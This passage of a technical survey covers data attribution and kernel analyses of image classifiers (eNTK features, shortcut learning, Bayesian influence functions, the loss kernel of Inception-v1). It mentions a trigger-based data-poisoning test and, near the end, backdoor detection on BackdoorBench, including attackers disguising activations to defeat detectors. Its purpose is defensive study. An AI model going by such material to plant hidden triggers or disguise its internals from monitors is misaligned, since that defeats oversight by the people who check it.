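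Ilyas and colleagues flipped many CIFAR-10 predictions by removing a small, well-chosen group of images from the training set. This doesn't contradict the trace-kernel plots, because an image's term in a sum isn't the effect of removing it. The bulk claim describes how one surrogate divides its logit among training images and doesn't imply that a prediction would survive the loss of its top-ranked images.

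### Scoring images by lost information

If training images are interchangeable, the score of a group should depend on what the rest of the training set already supplies. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use the eNTK to build such a score. Their surrogate is a Gaussian process, a model that gives each output as a bell curve instead of a single number. The kernel determines how much a training image narrows the curve for a query. If v is the variance of the query's curve, the information lost by removing a group S is

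½ ln( v without S / v with S )

If removing S raises the variance from 0.5 to 2, the loss is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Removing two near-duplicates together may change the variance a lot, even if removing only one hardly changes it. The method builds a group one image at a time, each time adding the image that increases the loss most. A faster version, information gain, measures how much S would narrow the curve if S were the whole training set.

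The variance formula uses the kernel and an assumed noise level, not the labels. The score therefore can't distinguish an image that supports a prediction from one that opposes it, and it doesn't account for whether a label is wrong.

Tailor and colleagues tested each method on 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 queries. They removed the training images that the method chose from the query's own class, then retrained a ResNet-9. Their own methods caused the most misclassifications, but TRAK came very close. Their lead was much clearer with a small network on clothing images.

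They also ran a poisoning test in which each class had its own trigger, a small black-and-white pattern in the corner. They added each trigger to 50 training images of its class and relabeled those images as the next class. For each of 100 test images with a trigger, they counted how many of the 50 training images with the same trigger were among the 50 that a method ranked highest.

| Method | Share of the 50 images found |
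| --- | --- |
| Information loss | 1.000 |
| Last-layer similarity | 0.985 |
| Information gain | 0.974 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.058 |
| Random choice | 0.011 |
| TRAK | 0.009 |

The second row is surprising because it uses essentially the same last-layer kernel that failed with the yellow squares. The two experiments used different networks and triggers, and one had ten times as many poisoned images as the other, so it is unclear why their results differ. Still, the yellow-square result does not show that last-layer features always lose information about a trigger.

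TRAK and influence functions did badly on this test, probably in part because both give little weight to training images that the network fits confidently, such as the ones with the trigger. The low scores they gave these images aren't necessarily errors, because the 50 images are interchangeable and removing any one of them would have little effect. Methods do well on the test by finding images with the same trigger, which is closer to the similarity question.

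These scores can also be used to choose a small training set. A ResNet-9 retrained on 500 CIFAR-10 images chosen by information gain reached 35.3 per cent accuracy, against 30.8 per cent with randomly chosen images and 15.7 per cent with images chosen by TRAK. Much of TRAK's deficit came from picking too many images from some classes. Information loss also did poorly, because it selects images whose removal does damage, and those don't necessarily make a good training set on their own.

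### Data Shapley values

Data Shapley values measure how much each training image contributes to a model's overall test accuracy. Suppose we add the training images one by one, retraining the model and measuring its accuracy each time. An image's Shapley value is the change in accuracy when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. For example, if accuracy is 50 per cent without either of two near-identical photographs and 80 per cent with one or both, the first to be added raises accuracy by 30 points and the second has no effect, so each has a value of 15 points. Both have a leave-one-out effect of zero, because removing only one of them leaves accuracy at 80 per cent.

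Even a sample of orders takes far too many training runs for a large network. A method called FreeShap replaces each run with kernel regression on the eNTK, which has a direct solution for any subset S:

prediction = K_TS (K_SS + γI)⁻¹ Y_S

Here K_SS holds the kernel values among the images in S, K_TS holds those between the test images and S, Y_S holds the labels, and γ is a damping constant. In *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, Shin, Rho and Kang (2026) speed this up by keeping only the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a pretrained ResNet-18, keeping 1 per cent of the eigenvectors made the computation 13 times faster, cutting it from 49 minutes to under 4.

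Shin and colleagues then selected the most valuable 1 to 20 per cent of the images. Average accuracy across these subset sizes was 77.0 per cent with the shortened kernel and 72.6 per cent with the full one. When they removed the most valuable images instead, accuracy fell slightly more with the full kernel's rankings. Both tests measured the accuracy of kernel regression, not of a retrained ResNet-18, so the results show which images matter to the surrogate.

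They also gave 10 per cent of the images wrong labels and inspected the lowest-valued 1 to 20 per cent. With the full kernel, they found 62.6 per cent of the wrong labels on average over these sizes. With the shortened version, they found 61.6 per cent using 1 per cent of the eigenvectors and 66.9 per cent using 5 per cent. A random ranking would average 10.5 per cent. A perfect ranking would average 77.5 per cent, because inspecting fewer than a tenth of the images can't reveal every wrong label.

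They prove that two kernel models can make identical predictions when trained on all the data and still assign different Shapley values. In one of their constructions, training images with opposite labels cancel exactly in the full set, so both models predict zero. The labels don't balance in most subsets, and models trained on those subsets make different predictions. Any surrogate in this section could therefore match ResNet-18 perfectly after full training and still be wrong about what ResNet-18 would learn from part of the training set.

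## Features read from the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel

The trace-kernel surrogate in the previous section writes each logit as a sum of contributions from thousands of training images, with no small group dominating. The terms of such a sum can also be grouped by patterns that many training images share. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, take these patterns from the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel and call the resulting terms features. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the same features to explain why networks learn shortcuts.

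### Splitting the output into features

Suppose a network starts with outputs of zero, trains on the squared error until it converges, and keeps the same tangent kernel throughout. Its output on a query x is then given by the same kernel regression that FreeShap uses, but without damping:

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ Y

where K holds the kernel values among the training images, k(x) those between the query and the training images, and Y the labels. An eigenvector v of K is a list with one number per training image that K only rescales, so that Kv = λv. Writing K⁻¹ in terms of its eigenvectors splits the output into one feature per eigenvector:

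f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (1/λᵢ) (k(x) · vᵢ) (vᵢ · Y)

These features add up exactly to f(x). The largest entries of vᵢ show which training images define feature i.

For example, two similar training images with targets 1 and 0 might each have a kernel value of 5 with itself and 4 with the other. One eigenvector of the kernel matrix is proportional to (1, 1), with eigenvalue 9, and describes what the images share. The other is proportional to (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1, and describes how they differ. The target vector (1, 0) is the sum of a part along each eigenvector, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). For a query with kernel values of 4.7 and 4.3, the shared feature contributes (4.7 × 0.5 + 4.3 × 0.5)/9 = 0.5 and the other contributes (4.7 × 0.5 − 4.3 × 0.5)/1 = 0.2, so the output is 0.7.

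The eigenvalues also determine how fast the network learns each feature. Under gradient descent on the squared error, the outputs on the training images change at the rate −K(f − Y). Along eigenvector vᵢ, K simply multiplies by λᵢ, so the error in that direction shrinks as

error at time t = e^(−λᵢt) × starting error

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. At t = 0.5, the error in the shared direction is down to about 1 per cent of its starting value, while the error in the other direction is still at 61 per cent. The network has learned the average target of the two images but is much worse at telling them apart. This tendency to learn directions with large eigenvalues first is called spectral bias.

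### Useful features and robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe computed features for MNIST and for 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes. They used the kernels of infinitely wide networks with up to five fully connected layers or up to two convolutional layers. A formula gives the kernel of such a network before training, and the kernel stays fixed during training.

They treated each feature as a classifier. They measured its usefulness by its accuracy on validation images, and called it useful if it beat guessing. They measured its robustness by its accuracy after an attack that shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the feature's loss. The shift was at most 8/255 of the brightness range for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 of it for MNIST. A feature that classifies 70 per cent of the images correctly before the attack and none afterwards is useful but not robust.

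Among the first 100 features, those with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, on both datasets and across the kernels. Many others were useful but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack. Because of spectral bias, a wide network should learn the robust features first and then gain accuracy from the fragile ones. This would explain why accuracy can rise during training while robustness falls.

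Tsilivis and Kempe made a gradient saliency map of each feature. Judging from the maps for one photograph, of a car, the fourth feature seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. The first five features looked much the same under seven kernels. The useful but fragile features looked like random noise. The kernels involve no trained weights, so the features show what an architecture would learn easily from these images, which may differ from what a particular trained network has learned.

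The researchers also built kernel machines from only the most robust features. For cars and planes, this gave some resistance to attacks, with the most resistance at an intermediate number of features. For MNIST, the researchers could not get good accuracy without losing robustness.

On real networks with 1,000 and 10,000 hidden units, trained with a small learning rate, pixel changes computed from the kernel without access to the networks' weights lowered accuracy about as much as changes computed from the networks' own gradients. The kernel thus describes very wide networks that train slowly. This result does not establish whether it also describes an ordinary ResNet.

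### Why a shortcut can have a large eigenvalue

In these experiments, "robust" only means that a feature survives small pixel changes. A robust feature can still be a shortcut, such as the water behind a duck. Lim and colleagues argue that shortcuts tend to have large eigenvalues when most training images contain them.

Their proof covers linear networks, whose tangent kernel is proportional to the inner product of two inputs. The training images form clusters, where cluster k contains a share πₖ of the images and has mean μₖ. Let s be the average variance within clusters. If the means are at right angles to each other, each has its own feature, which measures how far an image lies along that mean:

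eigenvalue = s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²

size of the final weight = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²)

Consider two clusters whose means have length 1, with a variance of 0.1 in each.

| | Large cluster | Small cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the training images | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Eigenvalue | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Size of the final weight | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Size of the final weight with zero variance | 1 | 1 |

The network learns the large cluster's feature five times as fast as the small cluster's. At the start of training, the weight on the large cluster's feature grows nine times as fast as the other weight, because nine times as many images increase it. By the end, the ratio of the two weights has fallen to 1.8, so longer training reduces the imbalance but does not remove it.

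The remaining imbalance comes from the variance. A weight w leaves an error of 1 − w at the centre of its cluster, but it also adds noise of w²s to the squared error over the whole training set. The best weight minimises π(1 − w)² + sw², which gives w = π/(π + s). For the small cluster, few images benefit from a larger weight, so the noise keeps the weight low. With no variance, both weights reach 1.

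If the two clusters have opposite labels, an image that lies equally far along both means gets the large cluster's label, because 0.9 is greater than 0.5. In a dataset of birds, the large cluster might be waterbirds on water and the small one landbirds on water. An ambiguous bird on water would tend to get the label "waterbird".

But waterbirds on water share a body shape as well as a background, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two the large cluster's feature represents. Lim and colleagues examined this using saliency maps from a two-layer convolutional network. For features with large eigenvalues, the maps highlighted the background in Waterbirds and a small patch that the researchers had added to MNIST digits. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the task is to recognise blond hair, these maps highlighted the edges of the face or the background instead of the hair.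 The researchers judged the maps by eye, already knowing what the shortcut was.

A large eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee a large final weight. If the small cluster's mean had length 4, its eigenvalue would be 1.7, the larger of the two, but its weight would be only about 0.24. Lim and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to clusters whose means have similar lengths.

### Margins are not the only cause

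An earlier explanation attributes shortcut learning to the tendency of gradient descent to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the closest training points. The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the outputs and gradually moves towards the boundary with the largest margin. That boundary may depend on a shortcut even when the real feature alone would classify every training image correctly. A standard remedy is to penalise large outputs by adding (λ/2)f(x)² to the loss.

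Lim and colleagues prove that this remedy does not always remove the preference for a shortcut. A very strong penalty keeps all outputs close to zero, where the slope of the cross-entropy loss has the same size for every image. The ratio between the weights then approaches the ratio for squared error, 1.8 in the example. If the loss is already the squared error, the penalty divides every weight by 1 + λ, so λ = 1 turns 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.45 and 0.25 and does not move the boundary. A two-layer network trained on four clusters of points in a plane behaved as predicted.

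The proof shows that margins are not the only cause of shortcut learning, but it doesn't show how much they contribute in an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy.

### Predictability and availability

To test the theory on larger networks, Lim and colleagues defined two measures for any labelling g of the training images with +1 and −1. Predictability is the average product of g and the true labels. If the two agree on 95 per cent of the images, it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. (The values they report appear to be plain rates of agreement, since they give 0.95 for this case.) Availability measures how closely g matches the top eigenvectors of the eNTK:

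availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. For the two similar images in the first example, the labelling (1, 1) has an availability of 0.99 and (1, −1) has 0.11. Labellings with high availability should be quick to learn.

They applied these measures to a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Waterbirds or CelebA. In the Waterbirds training set, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 per cent of landbirds over land, while the test set is balanced. The network labelled 93 per cent of test waterbirds on water as waterbirds, but only 47 per cent of those on land. It also labelled 24 per cent of landbirds on water and fewer than 1 per cent of landbirds on land as waterbirds. The researchers therefore defined the shortcut label as "waterbird" for waterbirds on water and "landbird" for everything else. For CelebA,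 the shortcut label was "blond" only for blond women.

The table shows the availability of the shortcut label minus that of the true label after 1,000 training steps, over five runs. In the two MNIST datasets, the colour of the digit or the presence of a patch matches the label for 95 per cent of the training images.

| Dataset | Network | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Cross-entropy with penalty |
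| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-18 | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.018 ± 0.006 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |
| Coloured MNIST | Two layers | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 | 0.073 ± 0.022 |
| Patched MNIST | Two layers | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 | 0.014 ± 0.004 |

Every difference is positive, as the theory predicts, but most are small. The spread of 0.045 for Waterbirds is three times the difference. This spread may be a misprint, because Lim and colleagues describe the shortcut label's availability as consistently higher.

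On Waterbirds, the network's test predictions matched the shortcut label for about 83 per cent of images and the true label for about 82 per cent, under all three losses. The penalty on large outputs therefore did not stop the network from using the background. The slightly better match with the shortcut label is not independent evidence, because the researchers chose that label to fit the test predictions.

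The two ResNet-18 comparisons have another weakness. Both shortcut labels differ from the true labels only by moving some images from the rarer class to the more common one, which brings them closer to a uniform labelling, where every image has the same label. Lim and colleagues found in a further test that a uniform labelling can have high availability. They shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40 per cent and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, which at first classified every bird as a landbird. A label based only on the background had lower availability than the true label, even though the final predictions followed the background more closely. The small differences for Waterbirds and CelebA may therefore partly reflect class imbalance. Coloured MNIST is the best evidence in the table because it shows the largest difference even though its classes are nearly balanced.

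Availability did track the effect of pretraining in a dog-versus-cat task where most cats in the training images were dark and most dogs were light. In a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, the colour-based shortcut label had higher availability than the true label, and the network relied on the shortcut. In one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, the true label had higher availability, and the predictions followed it more closely. Shah and colleagues had also found that pretraining changes which shortcuts a network uses.

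### A kernel that changes during training

The argument from spectral bias assumes that the kernel stays fixed. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how much it changes in networks of ordinary width. They define the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus the cosine between them, treating each matrix as a list of numbers. The distance between a matrix and the same matrix with every value doubled is therefore zero. If training lowered the kernel value between the two similar images in the first example from 4 to 0, making them unrelated, the distance would be about 0.22.

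In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the kernel changed rapidly in the first few epochs and then more slowly, at a steady rate. Fort and colleagues also trained networks normally up to a chosen point and then continued training with the kernel frozen. Freezing it after three or four epochs gave results about three times as good as freezing it at the start, and freezing it 15 to 45 per cent of the way through training performed about as well as normal training.

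Features computed from the initial kernel are therefore a poor guide to such a network, and this is consistent with TRAK's use of gradients from the end of training. The early changes complicate the account of shortcuts, because networks tend to learn shortcuts early, when the kernel is changing fastest. The formula for the final weights doesn't need a fixed kernel, since it describes the best linear fit regardless of how the network reaches it, but it covers only linear functions.

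Measuring availability with the eNTK at each training step accounts for changes in the kernel but makes cause and effect harder to separate. Earlier studies found that the kernel's top eigenvectors align more closely with the labels as a network learns. A shortcut label could therefore have high availability after 1,000 steps because the network has already learned it.

Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the tangent kernel of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 during standard training and during adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the current network. In adversarial training, the kernel changed more in the first few epochs and then almost stopped changing. Its 20 largest eigenvalues also made up a larger share of the total. They conclude that the network came to depend more on its most robust features, but they inferred the robustness of those features from the fixed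 kernels of very wide networks and did not measure it in the trained kernel.

### How many features matter

Inspecting features is practical only if a few of them account for most of the kernel. In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) measured this for a ResNet-18 trained network and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They used an effective rank, the number of largest eigenvalues needed to reach 95 per cent of the sum of all the eigenvalues. A full kernel for the ImageNet training set would have about 1.7 trillion entries, so they replaced the ImageNette photographs with 500 synthetic images designed to produce similar activations in the network.

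The kernel for each class's logit had an effective rank of between 31 and 41, out of a possible 500. Mahowald and colleagues combined the gradients of these images into five artificial ones. A kernel model built from those five reached 76 per cent accuracy and agreed with the network on 78 per cent of test images.

A person could look through 40 features per class, but the kernel might not be low-rank for real photographs. Synthetic images made to summarise a dataset may vary less than the dataset does, and the ten classes are a small part of ImageNet. The remaining 5 per cent can also matter, because each feature's formula divides by its eigenvalue, so a direction that contributes little to the kernel may still contribute a lot to the output.

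When Mahowald and colleagues grouped the images into ten clusters, the main directions within each cluster lay almost entirely within the kernel's top directions. However, roughly 14 per cent of the kernel's variation lay outside the main directions of all the clusters combined, so examining one cluster at a time would miss some of the features that relate different clusters.

### Comparison with known features

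Nobody has a complete list of the features that an image classifier uses, so it is hard to check whether eigenvectors find the right ones. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested the method on small networks whose algorithm is known. The networks use sine and cosine waves to add two numbers modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. Their kernels change during training, so the fixed-kernel theory does not apply to them.

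In a network with 512 hidden units, the eNTK had two distinct blocks of 56 large eigenvalues. The first block's eigenvectors matched the waves for the two inputs, and the second block's matched the waves for their sum and difference. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.5 for the waves of one input, and the second scored 26.5 for the waves of the sum. Random directions scored about 1.8.

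The network fitted its training examples long before it could add pairs of numbers it had not seen. Its accuracy on new pairs then rose suddenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The second block's match with the sum waves grew fastest near the start of that jump, which suggests that these eigenvectors reflect something the network learned. The first block matched its waves before training began, because of how the network encodes its inputs, so a match at the end of training does not by itself show that a network learned a feature.

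Lin found similar matches in a small transformer trained on the same task. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, eNTK eigenvectors identified 13 of 14 grammatical features better than the main directions of variation in the model's activations. None of these models processes images, and Lin describes the evidence as correlational. Showing that a network uses a feature would require changing the feature inside the network and checking whether the outputs change as expected.

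## The loss kernel of Inception-v1

The loss kernel compares images using thousands of settings of a trained network's weights, whereas the tangent kernel and the influence function use gradients at a single setting. The researcher repeatedly perturbs the weights while keeping the training loss low, and records the loss on each image every time. Two images count as alike if their losses tend to rise and fall together. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) used this measure to map how Inception-v1 organises ImageNet. It built on the Bayesian influence function, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues developed to estimate influence without inverting a Hessian (*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, 2026).

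### When the Hessian has no inverse

The classical derivation follows one minimum of the training loss as a training image is weighted more heavily, but a neural network often has no single minimum to follow. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, f(x) = abx, and has one training example with input 1 and target 1. The loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1, including at a = b = 1 and at a = 2, b = ½. At a = b = 1, all four entries of the Hessian are 1. Its eigenvalues are 2, in the direction where both weights grow together, and 0, along the curve, so the matrix has no inverse.

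The weights of an ordinary image classifier can also change without affecting its outputs, for example when the weights entering a ReLU unit are doubled and those leaving it are halved. Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but the attribution scores then depend on the damping constant.

Statisticians call such models singular. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe set out in a 2009 book, studies the set of weights whose loss is within a small margin m of the minimum. It measures a model's complexity by how fast the volume of this set shrinks as m does. With one weight w and a loss of w², the set's width is proportional to m^(1/2). With a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near the minimum, the width is proportional to m^(1/4) and shrinks more slowly. This exponent is the learning coefficient, and a lower value means a simpler model. Adam and colleagues borrow the idea of studying the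 low-loss region around a trained network instead of its exact weights, many details of which are arbitrary.

### From a derivative to a covariance

Kreer and colleagues replace the single trained network with a probability distribution over weights, in which a lower training loss makes a setting more likely. If training image z has an extra weight δ, the probability of the weights w is proportional to

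exp(−nR(w) − δL(z, w))

where nR(w) is the sum of the losses on all n training images. (A further factor, which does not involve δ, keeps the distribution finite.) The expected loss on a query q is then a ratio of two integrals:

E[L(q)] = ∫ L(q, w) exp(−nR(w) − δL(z, w)) dw / ∫ exp(−nR(w) − δL(z, w)) dw

Differentiating either integral with respect to δ brings down a factor of −L(z, w). By the quotient rule, the top integral contributes −E[L(q)L(z)] and the bottom one contributes +E[L(q)]E[L(z)]. At δ = 0, the derivative is therefore

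dE[L(q)]/dδ = −(E[L(q)L(z)] − E[L(q)]E[L(z)]) = −Cov(L(q), L(z))

This is the Bayesian influence function. It needs no Hessian and no minimum, so researchers can compute it at any checkpoint.

A distribution with only four equally likely settings shows how it works.

| Setting of the weights | Loss on z | Loss on q | Loss on another image, u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
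| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The covariance of the losses on z and q is 0.03, so adding a second copy of z to the training set should lower the expected loss on q by about 0.03. The second copy multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−loss on z), which favours setting 1. This lowers the expected loss on q from 0.5 to 0.470, as predicted. The losses on z and u have a covariance of zero, so to a first approximation z has no influence on u.

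If the training loss were exactly quadratic around the trained weights, the weights would follow a normal distribution and the covariance would be, to first order, the damped influence function without its minus sign. The next term depends on the curvature of the losses on z and q, which the classical influence function ignores. Kreer and colleagues point out that the quadratic approximation isn't valid for neural networks, so the two methods can give different results.

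### Sampling near the trained weights

Averaging over every possible setting of a large network's weights is infeasible, and the aim is usually to explain one particular network. Kreer and colleagues therefore multiply the probability of each setting w by exp(−(γ/2)‖w − ŵ‖²), which favours settings close to the trained weights ŵ. A larger localisation strength γ makes this preference stronger.

They draw samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. Starting from ŵ, each step is

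w_new = w − (ε/2)(nβ g + γ(w − ŵ)) + √ε ξ

where g is the average loss gradient on a random batch, ε is the step size and ξ is a list of random numbers from a standard bell curve. The gradient pushes the weights towards low loss, the spring pulls them back towards ŵ, and the noise keeps them moving. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss restricts the weights. Kreer and colleagues compare it to the resolution at which the sampler examines the loss.

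In a direction where the average training loss has curvature h, the quadratic approximation gives the weights a variance of 1/(nβh + γ). Adam and colleagues set nβ to 20 and γ to 4,000 for their ImageNet map, which gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.016 in a flat direction. The loss restricts the weights more than the spring does only where the curvature exceeds 4,000/20 = 200. Few directions in a trained classifier are likely to be curved that sharply, so the spring probably restricts the weights more than the loss does overall. If the spring dominated in every direction, the first-order part of the covariance would reduce to gradient similarity, as an influence function does under heavy damping. The loss kernel could still differ from gradient similarity through its higher-order terms, because the noise moves millions of weights at once.

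At each sampling step, the researcher runs every image of interest through the network and records its loss. EK-FAC instead starts with a long calculation of the curvature, after which each score takes less computation. Sampling therefore suits large networks and few queries. On a language model with 2.8 billion weights, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. The main weakness of sampling is that the samples may not follow the intended distribution, because the sampler's usual guarantees may not hold in singular models.

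### The retraining test on CIFAR-10

Kreer and colleagues compared their method with EK-FAC, TRAK and gradient similarity by retraining a ResNet-9 with about two million weights. They set aside 2,500 CIFAR-10 images for a warm-up phase and drew random subsets from the other 47,500. They retrained the network 100 times and recorded the loss on all 10,000 test images. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds and varied the number of training images scored and the size of the subsets.

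The Bayesian influence function had about the same LDS as EK-FAC, slightly higher when few training images received scores and slightly lower when many did. Both methods consistently beat TRAK and gradient similarity. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network.

The result is less informative than it looks. TRAK used only one checkpoint, although Park and colleagues found that its accuracy depends heavily on averaging over many networks. The retrained networks were trained for one epoch, while the network under study was trained for eight. The scores also varied a lot between seeds, and the scores of different methods mostly rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions don't fully capture the effect of removing an image.

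The paper's formula for the LDS also differs from the usual one. It correlates across the 10,000 queries for each subset, whereas the usual formula correlates across subsets for each query. A method could score well on this version by predicting which test images are hard for every network, without predicting any effect of the choice of training images. If the experiment followed the formula as written, its scores are weaker evidence about counterfactual effects and are not comparable with those for TRAK or SOURCE in earlier sections.

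The method did worse on a small language model. It had an LDS of 0.110 when predicting the effect of fine-tuning the model on different subsets of Wikipedia text, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity, even after a wide search for good sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the sampler.

### From influence to a kernel

The loss kernel is the same covariance without the minus sign, computed for any two images:

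K(x, x′) = Cov(L(x), L(x′))

Dividing the covariance of the two losses by their standard deviations gives their correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. In the table above, the correlation between z and q is 0.95. Neither image has to come from the training set, so the kernel measures similarity between images and does not trace predictions to training images. Unlike the eNTK, the kernel depends on the images' labels, because the loss does.

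Adam and colleagues proved that if a network shares no weights between two tasks, and each image's loss depends only on the weights for its own task, the losses of images from different tasks have zero covariance. In this case, the sampler perturbs the two sets of weights independently, so the losses vary independently.

They checked this prediction on a small transformer trained to add and divide numbers modulo 97. Among 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the kernel showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for divisions of zero. The result is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it, because nobody has established that this transformer uses separate weights for the two tasks.

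### The map of ImageNet

For Inception-v1, Adam and colleagues computed the correlations between 10,000 random validation images, though an appendix gives the number as 2,500. They ran 15 chains of the sampler and kept 500 draws from each. This required 75 million evaluations of the loss, equal to about 59 passes through the ImageNet training set, and took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

Subtracting each correlation from 1 gives a distance between two images. UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points so that close neighbours stay close together, turns these distances into a map. The map has animals on one side and objects on the other, with fruit and vegetables in between. Among the animals, dogs form a large group that leads to other mammals such as primates, and then to birds. Reptiles, crustaceans and insects have their own regions nearby. Among the objects, musical instruments and vehicles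 also have their own regions. An image and its nearest neighbours often share a texture, shape, colour or layout. For example, a fluffy coat is close to fluffy animals, and cluttered rooms are close to one another.

To measure this organisation, the researchers used WordNet, a database of English words from which ImageNet takes its categories. WordNet arranges nouns in a tree, where "fox terrier" is below "dog" and "dog" is below "animal". For each image, they took the 30 other images with the highest correlations, leaving out those with the same label. They then computed the lift at each level of the tree:

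lift = (chance that a neighbour shares the image's ancestor at that level) / (chance that a random image does)

If 12 per cent of all images show dogs, and 24 of a fox terrier's 30 neighbours are dogs, the lift for "dog" is 0.80/0.12, or about 6.7. The lift is always 1 at the root of the tree, because every image shares that ancestor.

Lift was above 1, highest at intermediate levels of the tree, and higher for images from more specific categories. The kernel's neighbours therefore match WordNet much better than chance. But chance is a low standard, because dogs look more like other dogs than like trumpets. A simple measure of visual similarity would probably also have a lift above 1, and Adam and colleagues do not report the lift of any other kernel.

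### How the settings shape the map

The localisation strength γ changes which images are neighbours. Adam and colleagues grouped the images by average colour and computed a lift for colour as they had for WordNet categories. With weak localisation (γ = 100), neighbours tended to share a colour, and blue images had especially low correlations with orange ones. As γ increased, the lift for colour fell and the lift for WordNet categories rose sharply. The kernel changed little between γ = 900 and γ = 1,500, and the researchers used γ = 4,000 for the main map.

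The paper does not explain why this happens. A weak spring may let the weights drift far enough to damage the network's more specific features while its response to colour survives, in which case the category map would better describe the intact network. Or both maps may be accurate, since a classifier can use colour as well as shape. Either way, the map depends on the choice of γ as well as on the network. If someone chooses γ because the map looks meaningful, the map's agreement with WordNet is no longer independent evidence.

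Labels cause a second problem. The loss on a goldfish image depends directly on the final layer's weights for "goldfish", so random noise in those weights raises or lowers the loss on all goldfish images together, whatever the rest of the network has learned. Adam and colleagues found that ten sampling steps on an untrained network were enough to recover the labels of its inputs perfectly. Before drawing the map, they deleted every link between images with the same label, so that two goldfish images could not be neighbours merely because they shared a label.

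Deleting these links doesn't remove the final layer's noise from the correlations that remain. Suppose the network assigns some probability to "wolf" for both a photograph of a husky and one of a malamute. Noise that raises the "wolf" logit increases the loss on both, so the two images would be correlated even if only the final layer's weights moved. Keeping that layer fixed during sampling would show how much of the map comes from it. Kreer and colleagues restricted the sampler to some of the weights in their language models, but Adam and colleagues report no such test for Inception-v1.

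### Would activations give the same map?

Comparing images by their activations takes less computation than comparing them with the loss kernel, and researchers have used activations to map vision networks since at least 2019. Adam and colleagues call the relation between the two kinds of similarity an open question and report no comparison, so it is unknown whether their map of ImageNet shows anything that a map of Inception-v1's activations would miss. Researchers could test this by computing the lift of both kernels on the same 10,000 images and examining the pairs on which they differ.

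Kreer and colleagues compared the Bayesian influence function with EK-FAC on Inception-v1, but for only a few queries. In three of the four examples they discuss, both methods ranked the same training image as the most influential. But for a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method scored oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. The researchers suggest that both may be right, because oranges could help the network recognise fruit in general while making it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. On this view, the Bayesian method missed the second effect because its sampler settings were too coarse. The researchers did not vary the settings to test this.

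Work on detecting unusual inputs comes closest to a comparison with activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) start with a small set of trusted images that the network is known to process normally. They correlate the loss on a new image with the losses on the trusted ones, and flag the image if the correlations are low. Since the new image's true label is unknown, they compute its loss using the network's predicted label.

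They tested the method on BackdoorBench, a collection of networks secretly trained to misclassify any image containing a certain trigger. Over seven types of attack and four datasets, it had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method. In one CIFAR-10 network, a map of the correlations also separated ordinary images from images with a trigger, images altered to fool the network, and images unlike the training data. In language models, the method still worked when an attacker had disguised the activations so that detectors based on them failed. Loss correlations can therefore contain information that those detectors miss, but this doesn't show whether loss correlations and activations would arrange ordinary photographs differently.

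Keenan and colleagues explain their results with the shape of the loss. Changing the weights in a steep direction would harm the network's performance on normal images, so a hidden mechanism has to rely on flat directions. The sampler moves furthest in flat directions, which makes the mechanism visible. This argument holds only if the loss noticeably restricts the weights. If the spring is much stronger than the loss, the sampler moves about equally far in every direction.

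### Wrong labels and the variance of the loss

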